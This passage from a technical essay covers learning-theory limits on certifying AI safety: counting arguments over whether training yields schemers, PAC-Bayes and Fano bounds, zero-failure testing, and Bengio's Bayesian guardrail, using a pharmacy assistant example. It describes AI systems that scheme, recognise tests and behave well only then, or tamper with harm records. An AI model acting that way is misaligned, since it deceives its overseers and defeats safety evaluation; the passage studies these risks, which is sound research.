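In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. Many programs or weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them. Suppose that every program is a very long string of bits and that the code for addition takes up the first 1,000. Every string that begins with those 1,000 bits does addition, so these strings make up 2^(−1000) of the total. Memorising the 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, at 14.3 bits per answer, so programs that do this make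 up less than 2^(−14,000) of the total. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to learn addition.

On this view, a counting argument over programs is an argument about simplicity, and it could still favour schemers. If almost any goal would lead a schemer to behave well in training, the bits that specify its goal can take any value, so they don't reduce the total prior probability of schemers. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and s the number of extra bits needed for scheming, for example to recognise training and plan around it. All else equal, the prior odds of a schemer are 2^(g−s) to 1. If g = 100 and s = 80, schemers are favoured by about a million to one. If the two values are swapped, non-schemers are favoured by the same factor.

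The disagreement is then about g and s, and about whether bits are the right measure. One reply to Belrose and Pope held that a powerful AI would already be able to plan and deceive, which would make s small. It accepted that deception takes extra computation, and that a prior that penalises computation would count against schemers, though perhaps only slightly. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate place where any goal could be written. They also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Neither side measures g or s, so that figure seems too confident to me.

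An experiment from the same discussion supports parts of both positions. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the policy learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Counting all functions equally would have predicted failure even with the moved coins, since a vast number of rules fit those episodes and ignore the coin elsewhere. But the original failure shows that a preference for simple rules can lead to the wrong one.

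A more direct approach is to train many networks and count how often they learn each function. Mingard and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), training between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points. Scherlis and Belrose cite the results as evidence that training roughly follows the prior given by random initialisation, restricted to networks that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues caution that the argument rests on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, which real networks don't meet. Counting also works only for functions that appear often enough, so a million runs would probably miss a kind of schemer that appears once in a billion.

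The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* traces the trouble to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is ⅓ if the chord joins two random points on the circle, ½ if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and ¼ if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each answer comes from a uniform prior over a different description of the chord.

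One commenter replied that almost any way of describing AI systems would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless the description was built to favor them. The post's author answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. The author still treats counting arguments as evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training works. That seems reasonable, because a tiny share under one description can be a good reason to look for a selection process but doesn't rule one out.

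### One set of policies, several answers

The four warning signs make it possible to vary the prior and the definition of harm separately. One prior is uniform over all 65,536 policies. The other comes from a single unit with random weights, one for each warning sign. The unit adds the weights of the signs that are present to a random constant and answers if the total is positive. Each weight and the constant can be −1 or +1, and all 32 settings are equally probable.

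| What counts as harm | P(S), uniform over policies | P(S), random unit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when all four signs are present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answering when any sign is present | 1/32,768 | 3/16 |
| The same, or referring a question with no signs | 1/65,536 | 1/32 |
| Any departure from answering exactly when the number of signs is odd | 1/65,536 | 0 |

In the second row, safe policies are about 6,000 times as probable under the random unit as under the uniform prior, so the KL cost falls from 10.4 nats to 1.7. The third row differs from the second only in counting needless referrals as harm, which reduces P(S) by a factor of two under one prior and six under the other. In the fourth row, safe policies have zero probability under the random unit, because no single unit of this kind can separate odd numbers from even ones.

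P(S) is therefore undefined until someone specifies both a prior and a definition of harm. Using it to predict the outcome of training also requires evidence that the prior resembles the distribution of hypotheses that training produces.

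## When a high KL cost means that learning fails

Some problems are easy to learn even though every successful learner has an enormous KL divergence from every prior. On other problems, a high divergence does accompany failure, because the sample doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy.

### Easy to learn, impossible to certify

In the earlier threshold example, the assistant answered questions with low scores and referred the rest. Suppose the scores are now whole numbers with no upper limit. A learner that picks any threshold with a clean record can have a risk above ε only if the sample has no questions from a range just above or just below the correct threshold that contains a share ε of all questions. With n questions, this happens with probability at most 2(1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, that is below 5% once n reaches 368, whatever the distribution of scores. In general,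 the number of questions needed to keep this probability below δ grows like ln(1/δ)/ε.

Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved in 2020 that no PAC-Bayes bound based on KL divergence can explain this success. Take any learner, any sample size and any number N, however large. There is a distribution of questions, with a threshold that makes no errors on it, such that for every prior, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either

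- the KL divergence of the learner's posterior from the prior exceeds N, or
- the learner's risk exceeds ¼.

Livni and Moran note that fewer than 50 cases are enough for a good learner to keep its risk below ¼ with 99% confidence. Such a learner must therefore have both a risk below ¼ and a divergence above N in at least 5% of samples. The theorem allows the prior to be chosen last, so even someone who knew the distribution of questions could not choose a prior that avoids the problem.

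### How the divergence grows

Suppose a learner spreads its posterior evenly over all the whole-number thresholds with a clean record. The only scores that occur are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, up to ten to the power of a million, all equally common. If the lowest score that the pharmacist marks for referral is 10ᵇ, at least 90% of the clean thresholds lie between 10ᵇ⁻¹ and 10ᵇ. These thresholds all treat the scores that occur in the same way, so the learner has in effect put its threshold just below 10ᵇ, based on a single question.

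In another sample, that question would have a different score, and most of the posterior would move with it. With 1,000 questions and the correct threshold near the middle, the lowest referred score is typically about 1,000 steps above the threshold. The learner's risk is then about 0.001, and the posterior's divergence from even the best prior averages about 7.5 nats. If there were a million times as many possible scores, the divergence would rise by 13.8 nats, but the risk would stay at 0.001.

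A learner could avoid this problem by spreading its posterior evenly over the exponents instead of the numbers, but it would have the same problem with scores spaced much more widely, such as 10^10, 10^100 and 10^1,000. The theorem extends this pattern to all learners, and its proof has two steps.

The first uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics about regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. For any learner, Livni and Moran find a large set of scores on which the learner's output depends almost entirely on the order and marks of the scores in the sample, rather than their sizes. The difficult distribution for that learner is uniform over this set, with the correct threshold in the middle.

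The second step concerns the learner's sensitivity to one question. On this set, the probability that the learner refers a question depends almost entirely on how many sample scores lie below it. This probability must be near 0 for low scores and near 1 for high ones, and it can change much only at the n scores in the sample. At one of them, it therefore has to jump by roughly 1/n or more. Moving that score within the gap between its neighbours moves the jump too, and no single prior can be close to all the resulting posteriors. If the score has k possible positions and the jump has size J, then for at least a quarter of the positions the divergence is at least of order

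J² · ln k / ln ln k.

This has no upper limit, because k grows with the number of possible scores.

The difficulty disappears if the learner knows how the scores are distributed. The chain can then list about 1/ε thresholds, spaced so that every possible threshold agrees with one of them on all but a fraction ε/2 of questions, and pick the one with the best record. A uniform prior over 100 listed thresholds gives a divergence of only 4.6 nats. So no single distribution is hard for every learner, and the proof has to construct one for each learner.

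In an earlier example, rounding the threshold to the nearest hundredth gave a certificate, but that choice relied on this kind of knowledge. If all the scores were spread evenly between 0.502 and 0.504 and the correct threshold were 0.503, rounding would give 0.50, and the assistant would refer everybody, half of them needlessly.

### How much the theorem matters

Livni and Moran consider the slow growth of the divergence perhaps the biggest caveat to their result. A meaningful certificate requires a sample that grows with the number of possible scores, but the theorem guarantees only growth like log\*, the number of times one must take a logarithm to bring a number down to 1. For 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible scores, log\* to base 2 is 5.

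On a computer, the KL cost is finite. If the chain stores scores as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives each one a KL cost of 44 nats. About 5,200 clean cases are then enough to limit the risk to 0.01. That is fourteen times the 368 cases from the direct argument, but the chain could collect that many.

Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that the paper used a PAC-Bayes bound far from the tightest and that classification on a line has little practical interest, according to the conference's meta-review, *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020). Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's bound, an early version of the kl form, can fail, and that the result covers any class of rules that includes thresholds, such as linear classifiers in many dimensions. The first reply seems right because the theorem concerns the divergence itself, and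 a tighter formula doesn't help when the divergence is unbounded.

### Letting the prior depend on a pool of cases

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) repairs the bound by loosening the rule that the prior must not depend on the sample. It pairs each of the n training cases with an imaginary second case from the same distribution. The prior may depend on all 2n cases, but not on which member of each pair the learner trained on. Once the pairs are fixed, n fair coin tosses make that choice. The prior doesn't depend on the tosses, so a version of the usual proof still works.

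If a learner always puts its threshold at one of the scores in its sample, that threshold is one of the 2n scores in the pool, and a uniform prior over the pool gives a divergence of at most ln(2n). For 1,000 questions this is 7.6 nats, however many scores are possible. More generally, Grünwald and colleagues show that some learner with the lowest possible empirical risk has a divergence of at most d · ln(2n), where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1.

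The divergence also stays finite for any learner that uses no randomness. Given the pairs, such a learner has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, and a uniform prior over them gives a divergence of at most n · ln 2 nats. A single trained network therefore no longer has an infinite divergence, although a value close to n · ln 2 is too large for a useful bound.

The constants are poor. When some threshold makes no errors, the bound on the risk, averaged over samples, is about 29 · ln(2n)/n, which is 0.22 for 1,000 questions and 0.0035 for 100,000. The version that holds with 95% confidence has an extra term that exceeds 1 until the chain has about 269,000 questions. The result explains why thresholds are learnable under every distribution, but it greatly overstates how many cases are needed to learn them.

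### Gradient descent

Even this repair fails for some learners that do well on new cases. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies gradient descent on convex losses, where every local minimum is global. With suitable settings, gradient descent's average loss on new cases is within a constant times 1/√n of the best possible, regardless of the number of parameters.

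In their simpler example, each case is one of 2n² equally common kinds, and the model has one weight for each kind. The loss on a case is minus the weight for its kind. After training on n = 1,000 cases, the weights for the kinds in the sample are about 0.03 and the rest of the two million weights are zero. Anyone who sees the weights can tell which kinds were in the sample. If no kind occurs twice in the pool, they can also tell which member of every pair the learner trained on. That is n bits of information, or one bit per case, however large the sample is. But the loss on new cases differs from the loss on the sample by only about 0.03.

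The usual remedy is to add random noise to the final weights, so that they contain less information about the sample. Haghifam and colleagues give a second example in which this doesn't help. If the noise is small, the weights still reveal the sample, and if it is large enough to hide the sample, it changes the loss by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. As a result, both the classical PAC-Bayes bound and the conditional one are vacuous with a probability that doesn't shrink with n either.

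This example needs about 1.5 · n² · 2ⁿ parameters, which is over a trillion for n = 30, so we can infer little from it about ordinary networks. For each bound, the result also covers only the prior that minimises the average divergence. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether other priors might give better bounds with high probability.

### When the marks leave the answer open

The earlier example with four warning signs has 16 equally common kinds of question and 65,536 policies. Suppose only one policy is right, and every policy is equally likely to be that one. The pharmacist gives the correct response, answer or refer, for ten of these kinds. This leaves 2⁶ = 64 policies that fit. For each of the other six kinds, half of these policies answer and half refer.

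Any learner therefore has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the right policy. On average, it gets three of the six remaining kinds wrong, for a risk of 3/16, or 0.1875. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which describes the limits of learning without prior information.

Sixteen kinds are few enough for the pharmacist to mark them all. With 30 warning signs there are about 1.07 billion kinds, and a million random questions leave nearly all of them unmarked. The uniform prior conditioned on a clean record then has a risk of 0.4995. Its KL divergence from the uniform prior is about 693,000 nats, and the PAC-Bayes bound at 95% confidence is 0.4998, almost exactly the true risk. Each new kind of question adds 0.69 nats to the divergence but teaches the learner nothing about the other kinds.

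### One bit per label

For a fixed list of n questions, n binary labels can form at most 2ⁿ sequences. A learner that uses no randomness produces one policy for each sequence, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ policies. Suppose the right policy, or *target*, is drawn at random from a prior in which no policy has a probability above 2^(−b). Then the learner picks the target with probability at most 2^(n−b). With n = 10 and b = 16, this is 1/64, as before.

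When targets are drawn from a uniform prior and each has a KL cost of b bits, a learner needs at least b − 1 labels for an even chance of identifying the target. The KL cost therefore measures how many labels are needed. Randomising the learner doesn't help, because a randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic learners and does no better than the best of them.

Allowing a few mistakes changes little under this prior. With 1,024 kinds of question, the policies with at most ten mistakes have a KL cost of 656 nats, or 946 bits. By the same counting argument, a learner needs at least 945 labels to have an even chance of finding one of these policies. A learner that gets labels for 1,003 different kinds and guesses the other 21 has exactly an even chance.

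*Fano's inequality* extends this to noisy labels. It replaces the count of labels by the *mutual information* I between the target and the data, which is the average KL divergence of the Bayesian posterior from the prior. For M equally probable targets, it gives

P(learner picks the target) ≤ (I + ln 2) / ln M.

This follows from the earlier inequality for a fixed KL budget K, which limits the posterior probability of a set with prior probability p to at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p). Let the set be all matching pairs of target and output. If the output were independent of the target, a match would have probability 1/M. The actual joint distribution of target and output has a KL divergence of at most I from this independent distribution.

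With n binary labels, I is at most n · ln 2 nats, or n bits. If the pharmacist gives the wrong response at random 10% of the time, each label carries at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs nearly twice as many labels.

But one bit per label is a limit on the average over targets. For a particular target, a label carries log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the prior gave to that label, and this can be much more than one bit. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰ to a policy that refers questions about a certain drug, and all the rest to policies that answer them. If the pharmacist refers such a question, that one label raises the policy's probability from about one in a million to 1, a gain of 20 bits. Averaged over targets drawn from the prior, a label for the same question carries only about 0.00002 bits, because the pharmacist nearly always answers it.

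A policy with a tiny prior probability can therefore be quick to learn if competing policies disagree with it on common questions. The number of labels needed depends on how often they disagree, which the prior probability alone doesn't determine. Non-binary labels can provide even more information, as when a single recorded dose identified the correct policy among infinitely many.

Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, the Fano argument requires the target to be as unpredictable as a draw from the prior. A safe policy's low prior probability is therefore not enough to make the argument apply.

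### Lower bounds when the prior may be wrong

Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, looks for limits that hold when nature has not drawn the target from the learner's prior. Each possible truth θ has a positive weight π(θ), and the weights needn't add up to 1. Write R(σ, θ) for the risk of learner σ when θ is true, averaged over samples. The *prioritized risk* of a problem is the lowest value that any learner can achieve for the largest product

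π(θ) · R(σ, θ)

over all θ. If the prioritized risk is at least β, then for every learner there is some θ for which this product is at least β.

For example, suppose the weights lie between 0 and 1, and a learner's risk is below β for every truth θ that the prior favours, meaning every θ with a weight of ½ or more. Then the learner's risk must be above 2β for some θ with a weight below ½.

To find values for β, Majumdar adapts Fano's inequality and two other standard methods. One result also covers losses with no maximum. If θ is drawn from a distribution p, then for any λ > 0 the average risk of every learner is at least

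(1/λ) · [ρ − I], where ρ = −ln maxₐ E_p[ exp(−λ · loss(θ, a)) ]

and the maximum is over all fixed outputs a. The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality, as the PAC-Bayes proof did. In the example with 16 kinds of question and ten labels, the best choice of λ, about 41, gives a lower bound of 0.072. The exact value was 0.1875, so the inequality is valid but loose.

Majumdar also calculated lower bounds for a simulated agent that searches four rooms for a target among 20 objects. Some of the 400 environments were much more common than others, and the agent didn't know how unequal their frequencies were. The lower bound was higher when the agent had to choose from a smaller set of pre-trained policies. So the trade-off depends on the options the learner can choose from as well as on the prior.

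These results show that some θ is difficult, but not that the actual target is. When the loss is at most 1, the product can reach β only if π(θ) is at least β. So unless β is tiny, the prior gives the difficult θ more than a tiny weight, and the bound can't show that a learner fails on a safe policy of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Majumdar leaves open whether PAC-Bayes upper bounds match these lower bounds for any class of problems.

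### Human feedback as a narrow channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies both kinds of bound to AI systems trained on human feedback. In Cao's model, what a person wants shapes a judgement, the judgement shapes the feedback that the system receives, and some information is lost at each stage. The *capacity* C is an upper limit on how much information one piece of feedback carries about what the person wants, averaged over contexts.

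The lower bound assumes M equally likely wants, each with its own suitable action. A suitable action has a loss of at most ε, and an action that doesn't suit the want has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality then gives

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · [ 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M ]

for every system, whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 possible wants, a capacity of one bit, ε = 0 and Δ = 1, the risk is at least 0.8. To bring it down to 0.1, the capacity would have to be at least 8 bits.

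The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, so Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't bring the risk below the bound. That conclusion depends on how the model generates feedback. Each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn want, and the system has to act on that want without any further feedback about it. If the same want lay behind m labels, they could carry up to m · C, and in the example the lower bound would fall to zero at m = 9. Cao's conclusion applies to an assistant that has to guess from one remark what each new customer wants. The pharmacist, however, applies the same standard of harm to every question, so information about that standard can accumulate across the chain's labels.

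Cao's upper bound is the square-root form of PAC-Bayes, with a limit on the average KL divergence. The limit is m · C plus three other terms:

- m times the information that the context alone carries about the want,
- the information that the learner keeps about its sample beyond the wants themselves,
- the divergence of the average posterior from the prior.

The first term grows in proportion to m, so dividing by 2m inside the square root leaves C/2. For a capacity of one bit, this adds 0.59 to the empirical risk at every sample size. The learner's actual divergence may be much smaller, but then the bound's usefulness doesn't come from the capacity. Cao also notes that the two bounds apply to the same risk only if the sample comes from the same mixture of wants as the lower bound and the loss measured on the feedback matches the true loss.

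### Telling the two cases apart

A learner that succeeds and one that fails can have the same KL divergence and sample size. With 1,000 questions and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible scores for each, the learner whose threshold followed a single question has a divergence from the best prior that averages about 693 nats, and its risk is about 0.001. A second learner starts with the uniform prior over all policies for 30 warning signs and conditions it on a clean record for 1,000 different kinds of question. Its posterior also has a divergence of 693 nats, but its risk is 0.5. The PAC-Bayes formula gives an upper limit of about 0.50 on the risk of each learner.

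The chain can tell them apart by drawing one policy from each posterior and having the pharmacist mark 1,000 fresh questions. Because each policy is fixed before the marks arrive, the test involves no KL term. The threshold policy will make about one error, and the other policy about 500. If the threshold policy makes exactly one error, its risk is at most 0.0047 with 95% confidence.

If the fresh record is bad, the chain can check whether another learner could have done better with the original sample. It can draw pairs of policies from the prior, keep the pairs in which both have clean records on that sample, and count how often the two respond differently to fresh questions. This requires no marks, though it may take a lot of computing. If the target came from the prior, then, given the sample, it has the same distribution as a randomly drawn clean policy. The rate of disagreement therefore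 equals the average risk of such a policy, and for binary responses no learner can have an average risk below half that rate. In the example with 16 kinds and ten labels, the rate is 0.1875.

A high rate of disagreement means that the marks are not enough to determine the answer under this prior. The chain then needs more marks, or good reasons to use a prior that favours some of the remaining policies. If the disagreement is low but the fresh record is bad, most of the clean policies share the same mistakes, and the prior gave the target a low probability. Each fresh mark then provides far more than one bit of information, because adding the fresh marks to the sample rules out most of those policies at once.

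## Rare harms and differences that the sample does not show

When the pharmacy chain fixes a single policy before the test, it can put its whole prior on that policy, and the KL term is zero. Even then, tests that find no harm can't show that the policy never does harm, and it takes an enormous number of them to show that it does harm very rarely.

### No failures in n tests

A policy with risk p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. This probability equals δ when

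p = 1 − δ^(1/n),

and it is lower for any larger p. So if the chain responds to a clean record by claiming that the risk is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), the claim is false with probability at most δ. For large n the limit is close to ln(1/δ)/n, which at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

A better analysis of the same marks cannot lower this limit. If the chain gave a smaller limit, a policy with a risk between the two values would get a clean record with probability above δ, and the smaller limit would then be wrong. The limit is positive for every n, so the chain can never certify a risk of exactly zero.

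The table assumes that a pharmacist marks one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Limit on the risk, 95% confidence | Clean answers needed | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 25 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 25,000 years |

If one answer is harmful, the last requirement rises to 4.7 billion questions. A policy also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a risk of exactly 10⁻⁹ answers 3 billion questions without harm only 5% of the time, and to do so 95% of the time it needs a risk about 58 times lower.

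The prior again affects the number of clean cases required less than the target does. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the PAC-Bayes formula requires 15.4 billion clean cases when the KL divergence is zero, and 29.6 billion for a set with a prior probability of one in a million.

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testers would wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. Extrapolating that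 trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A chain that patches its assistant after each harmful answer faces the same difficulty, because the remaining failures become rarer.

The exception is systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. An assistant that can answer thousands of questions in parallel has some of this advantage. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

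### Yao's theorem on rare disasters

Yao adopts 10⁻⁹ as the highest error rate that society will accept from high-impact AI. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, only the argument that tolerance for failure shrinks as the possible damage grows. Yao illustrates the rate with a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second, which would fail on average once every 11.6 days. The same speed would help with testing, because the system could get through 3 billion test decisions in 35 days if a program could mark them.

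According to Yao's Theorem 5.6, a developer needs more than 1/p_d independent real-world samples to train a system to be safe against a class of disaster that occurs with probability p_d. The paper only sketches a proof, which is that the sample should have a high probability of including at least one such disaster. The probability of seeing none in m samples is (1−p_d)^m, so the developer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one with 1/p_d samples and a 95% chance with 3/p_d. This is the same as the zero-failure calculation, because the number of clean tests that rules out a rate p is also the number that would probably have revealed an event of that rate.

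The theorem is right about how long it takes to see a disaster, but a system can avoid a disaster without having seen one. For example, an assistant that refers every question about a child to a pharmacist will avoid a rare dosing disaster among children, even if no such case came up in training.

Developers can also collect rare cases on purpose. Suppose a dangerous combination of medicines comes up in one question in a million. The chain writes 1,000 questions about this combination, and the assistant answers all of them harmlessly. With 95% confidence, its harm rate on such questions is then at most 0.003, so these questions contribute at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ to its overall risk. The chain would need a billion randomly drawn questions to get the same limit.

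This method works only if the written questions resemble the real ones and somebody has thought of the combination. Yao argues that the most important test cases, such as those for preventing a novel pandemic, are impossible to generate. For dangers that nobody has imagined, the chain must rely on ordinary sampling and a limit of 3/n.

### How many clean tests make safety probable

A certificate doesn't give the probability that a policy is safe. For that, the chain has to start from prior odds and update them:

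posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the record if safe) / (probability of the record if unsafe).

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the chain buys an assistant from a supplier and gives odds of 1 to 999 that it is safe. If it is safe, it never does harm. If it is unsafe, it fails 1% of tests. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of safety by 1/0.99. A 99% probability of safety means odds of 99 to 1, so the chain needs

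n = ln(99 × 999) / (−ln 0.99) = 11.50 / 0.01005,

or 1,145 clean tests. Of the 11.5 nats in the numerator, 6.9 make up for the unfavourable prior odds and 4.6 go from even odds to 99 to 1.

| Prior odds of safety | Clean tests if unsafe policies fail 1% | If they fail one in a million | If they never fail in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 458 | 4.6 million | no number is enough |
| 1 to 999 | 1,145 | 11.5 million | no number is enough |
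| 1 to 10¹² | 3,207 | 32.2 million | no number is enough |

Like the KL cost, the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the prior probability, so making safety a billion times less probable from the start roughly triples the number of tests. That number is also inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a rate 10,000 times lower requires 10,000 times as many tests.

There are more than two kinds of real assistant, and the ones that rarely fail can dominate the result. Suppose the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of an unsafe assistant, and that one of the 999 parts belongs to an assistant that fails once in a million tests and the rest to assistants that fail 1% of them. After 1,145 clean tests, the probability of safety is only about 50%. Nearly all the rest is on the assistant that fails once in a million tests, because it is almost as likely as a safe assistant to pass them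 all. The chain's expected harm rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the remaining 0.5% probability that the assistant fails 1% of tests, but the tests don't establish whether the assistant is completely safe.

### When the odds never move

In the last column of the table, a safe and an unsafe policy respond identically to every question that the test can include. A clean record is equally probable for both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and odds of 1 to 999 do not change. Other statistical methods don't help, because any rule that accepts or rejects a policy based on its marks will accept the unsafe one as often as the safe one, say 95% of the time.

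This is a sound form of the claim that nobody can learn safety from samples. The conclusion follows from the marks alone, so the argument needs no step about the KL divergence, unlike Yao's zero-probability theorem. It holds for both finite and infinite samples. It also doesn't require safe policies to be improbable, since the sample would leave odds of 999 to 1 in favour of safety unchanged too.

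But the claim matters only if customers will ask the assistant questions that the test could never include. If their questions come from the same distribution D as the test questions, both policies have the same risk, and the difference between them never affects anyone.

The chain can put a number on the damage if it knows how the two distributions differ. Let L be the risk on the test distribution. Suppose that a share u of customers' questions are of kinds that never occur in the test, and that every other question is at most c times as common among customers as in the test. Each of those other questions then adds at most c times as much to the risk as it did in the test, and the new kinds add at most u in total, so the risk in use is at most

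c · L + u.

With L at most 0.003, c = 2 and u = 0.02, the limit is 2 × 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.026. More testing reduces the first term but not the second.

An AI system may itself create the difference between testing and use. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), warns that systems could recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Yao raises the same possibility to argue that average performance is a poor guide for capable systems. Suppose the supplier's assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of the questions that it takes to come from real customers and to none of the others. In use, it harms one customer in a hundred. If it mistakes one test question in 10,000 for a real one, its failure rate in the test is one in a million, and the chain needs 11.5 million clean tests to raise the probability of safety from 1 in 1,000 to 99%. If it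 never makes that mistake, no number of tests is enough.

In a separate theorem about audits, which is easy to confuse with this result, Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and causes a catastrophe on another input. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. How worried the chain should be depends on how probable the policy is and how often the bad input comes up. If customers ask the bad question and the tests are random samples of what they ask, more tests will eventually include it. The odds stay fixed however many tests are run only if the tests can't include that question.

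Only other kinds of evidence can change odds that the sample leaves fixed, such as questions from the new distribution or an examination of the policy's internal workings.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

Tests before release give an average over many questions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead look for an upper bound on the probability that one proposed action will do harm, which a guardrail could calculate while the system is running. Their hypotheses are *theories* about how the world produces the data. Each theory gives a probability that the action will do harm, but nobody knows which theory is true.

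They compare the situation to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A vote could go wrong if that member is in the minority. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's, but it may come from a theory that hardly anyone finds plausible. The guardrail therefore weighs pessimism against plausibility. Suppose the assistant wants to answer a question about a new medicine, and three theories remain.

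| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.0039 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0095. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail based on the average would allow the answer. The cautious guardrail uses the theory with the largest product, C, and blocks the answer.

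For independent data from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that from some point on, the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. They assume a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory, which eventually becomes more probable than any other. If the cautious theory has a lower posterior probability than the true theory but a larger product of posterior probability and probability of harm, its probability of harm must be larger. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by KL(true‖rival) on average, so it can take a very large number of observations to rule out a rival that makes almost the same predictions.

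Data from a working assistant usually aren't independent, since earlier answers influence later questions. The result for dependent data starts from the quantity

W = 1 / (posterior probability of the true theory).

If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of W after the next observation is at most its current value. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then limits the probability that W ever becomes large. So, with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability P*.

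The guardrail can therefore rank theories by posterior probability and list each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. If α is less than δ · P*, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1−δ. The highest probability of harm that any listed theory assigns to an action is then always an upper limit on the true probability.

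Suppose the supplier's assistant never does harm, but the chain gave this theory a prior probability of 0.001 and gave 0.999 to a theory in which 1% of answers are harmful. With δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005, and the false theory drops off the list after about 1,670 harmless answers. If the true theory had a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this would take about 138,000 answers, because the prior probability sets both the starting odds and the level at which the guardrail may ignore a theory.

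A false theory that agrees with the truth on all the data never drops off the list. The bound remains valid, and the guardrail blocks any action that is too dangerous under either theory. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the data show whether harm occurred with one in which they show whether somebody recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the odds between the two theories stay at their prior value. Once the records go wrong, the data favour the theory about records, even if the chain concerns actual harm. But if α is small enough, both theories will probably be on the list until the first failure, so a guardrail could still block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

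### Tests of the guardrail

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrails in a small simulation, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. An agent chose among ten actions, each with its own average reward. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determined these averages, so there were 1,024 theories, and the agent started with a uniform prior over them. If a reward exceeded a threshold, a bomb went off and the episode ended.

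With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and the agent died often. The theorem's guarantee holds only for α below P*, which was about 0.001 here. The estimated probability of harm was at least as high as the true one far more often than the theorem requires, but this overall figure is partly misleading. With large α, it came from less dangerous actions, while the guardrail usually underestimated harm for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

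Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities led to many deaths, because it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion and the risk accumulated over repeated actions. At 10% per action, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

### Does the true theory have positive prior probability?

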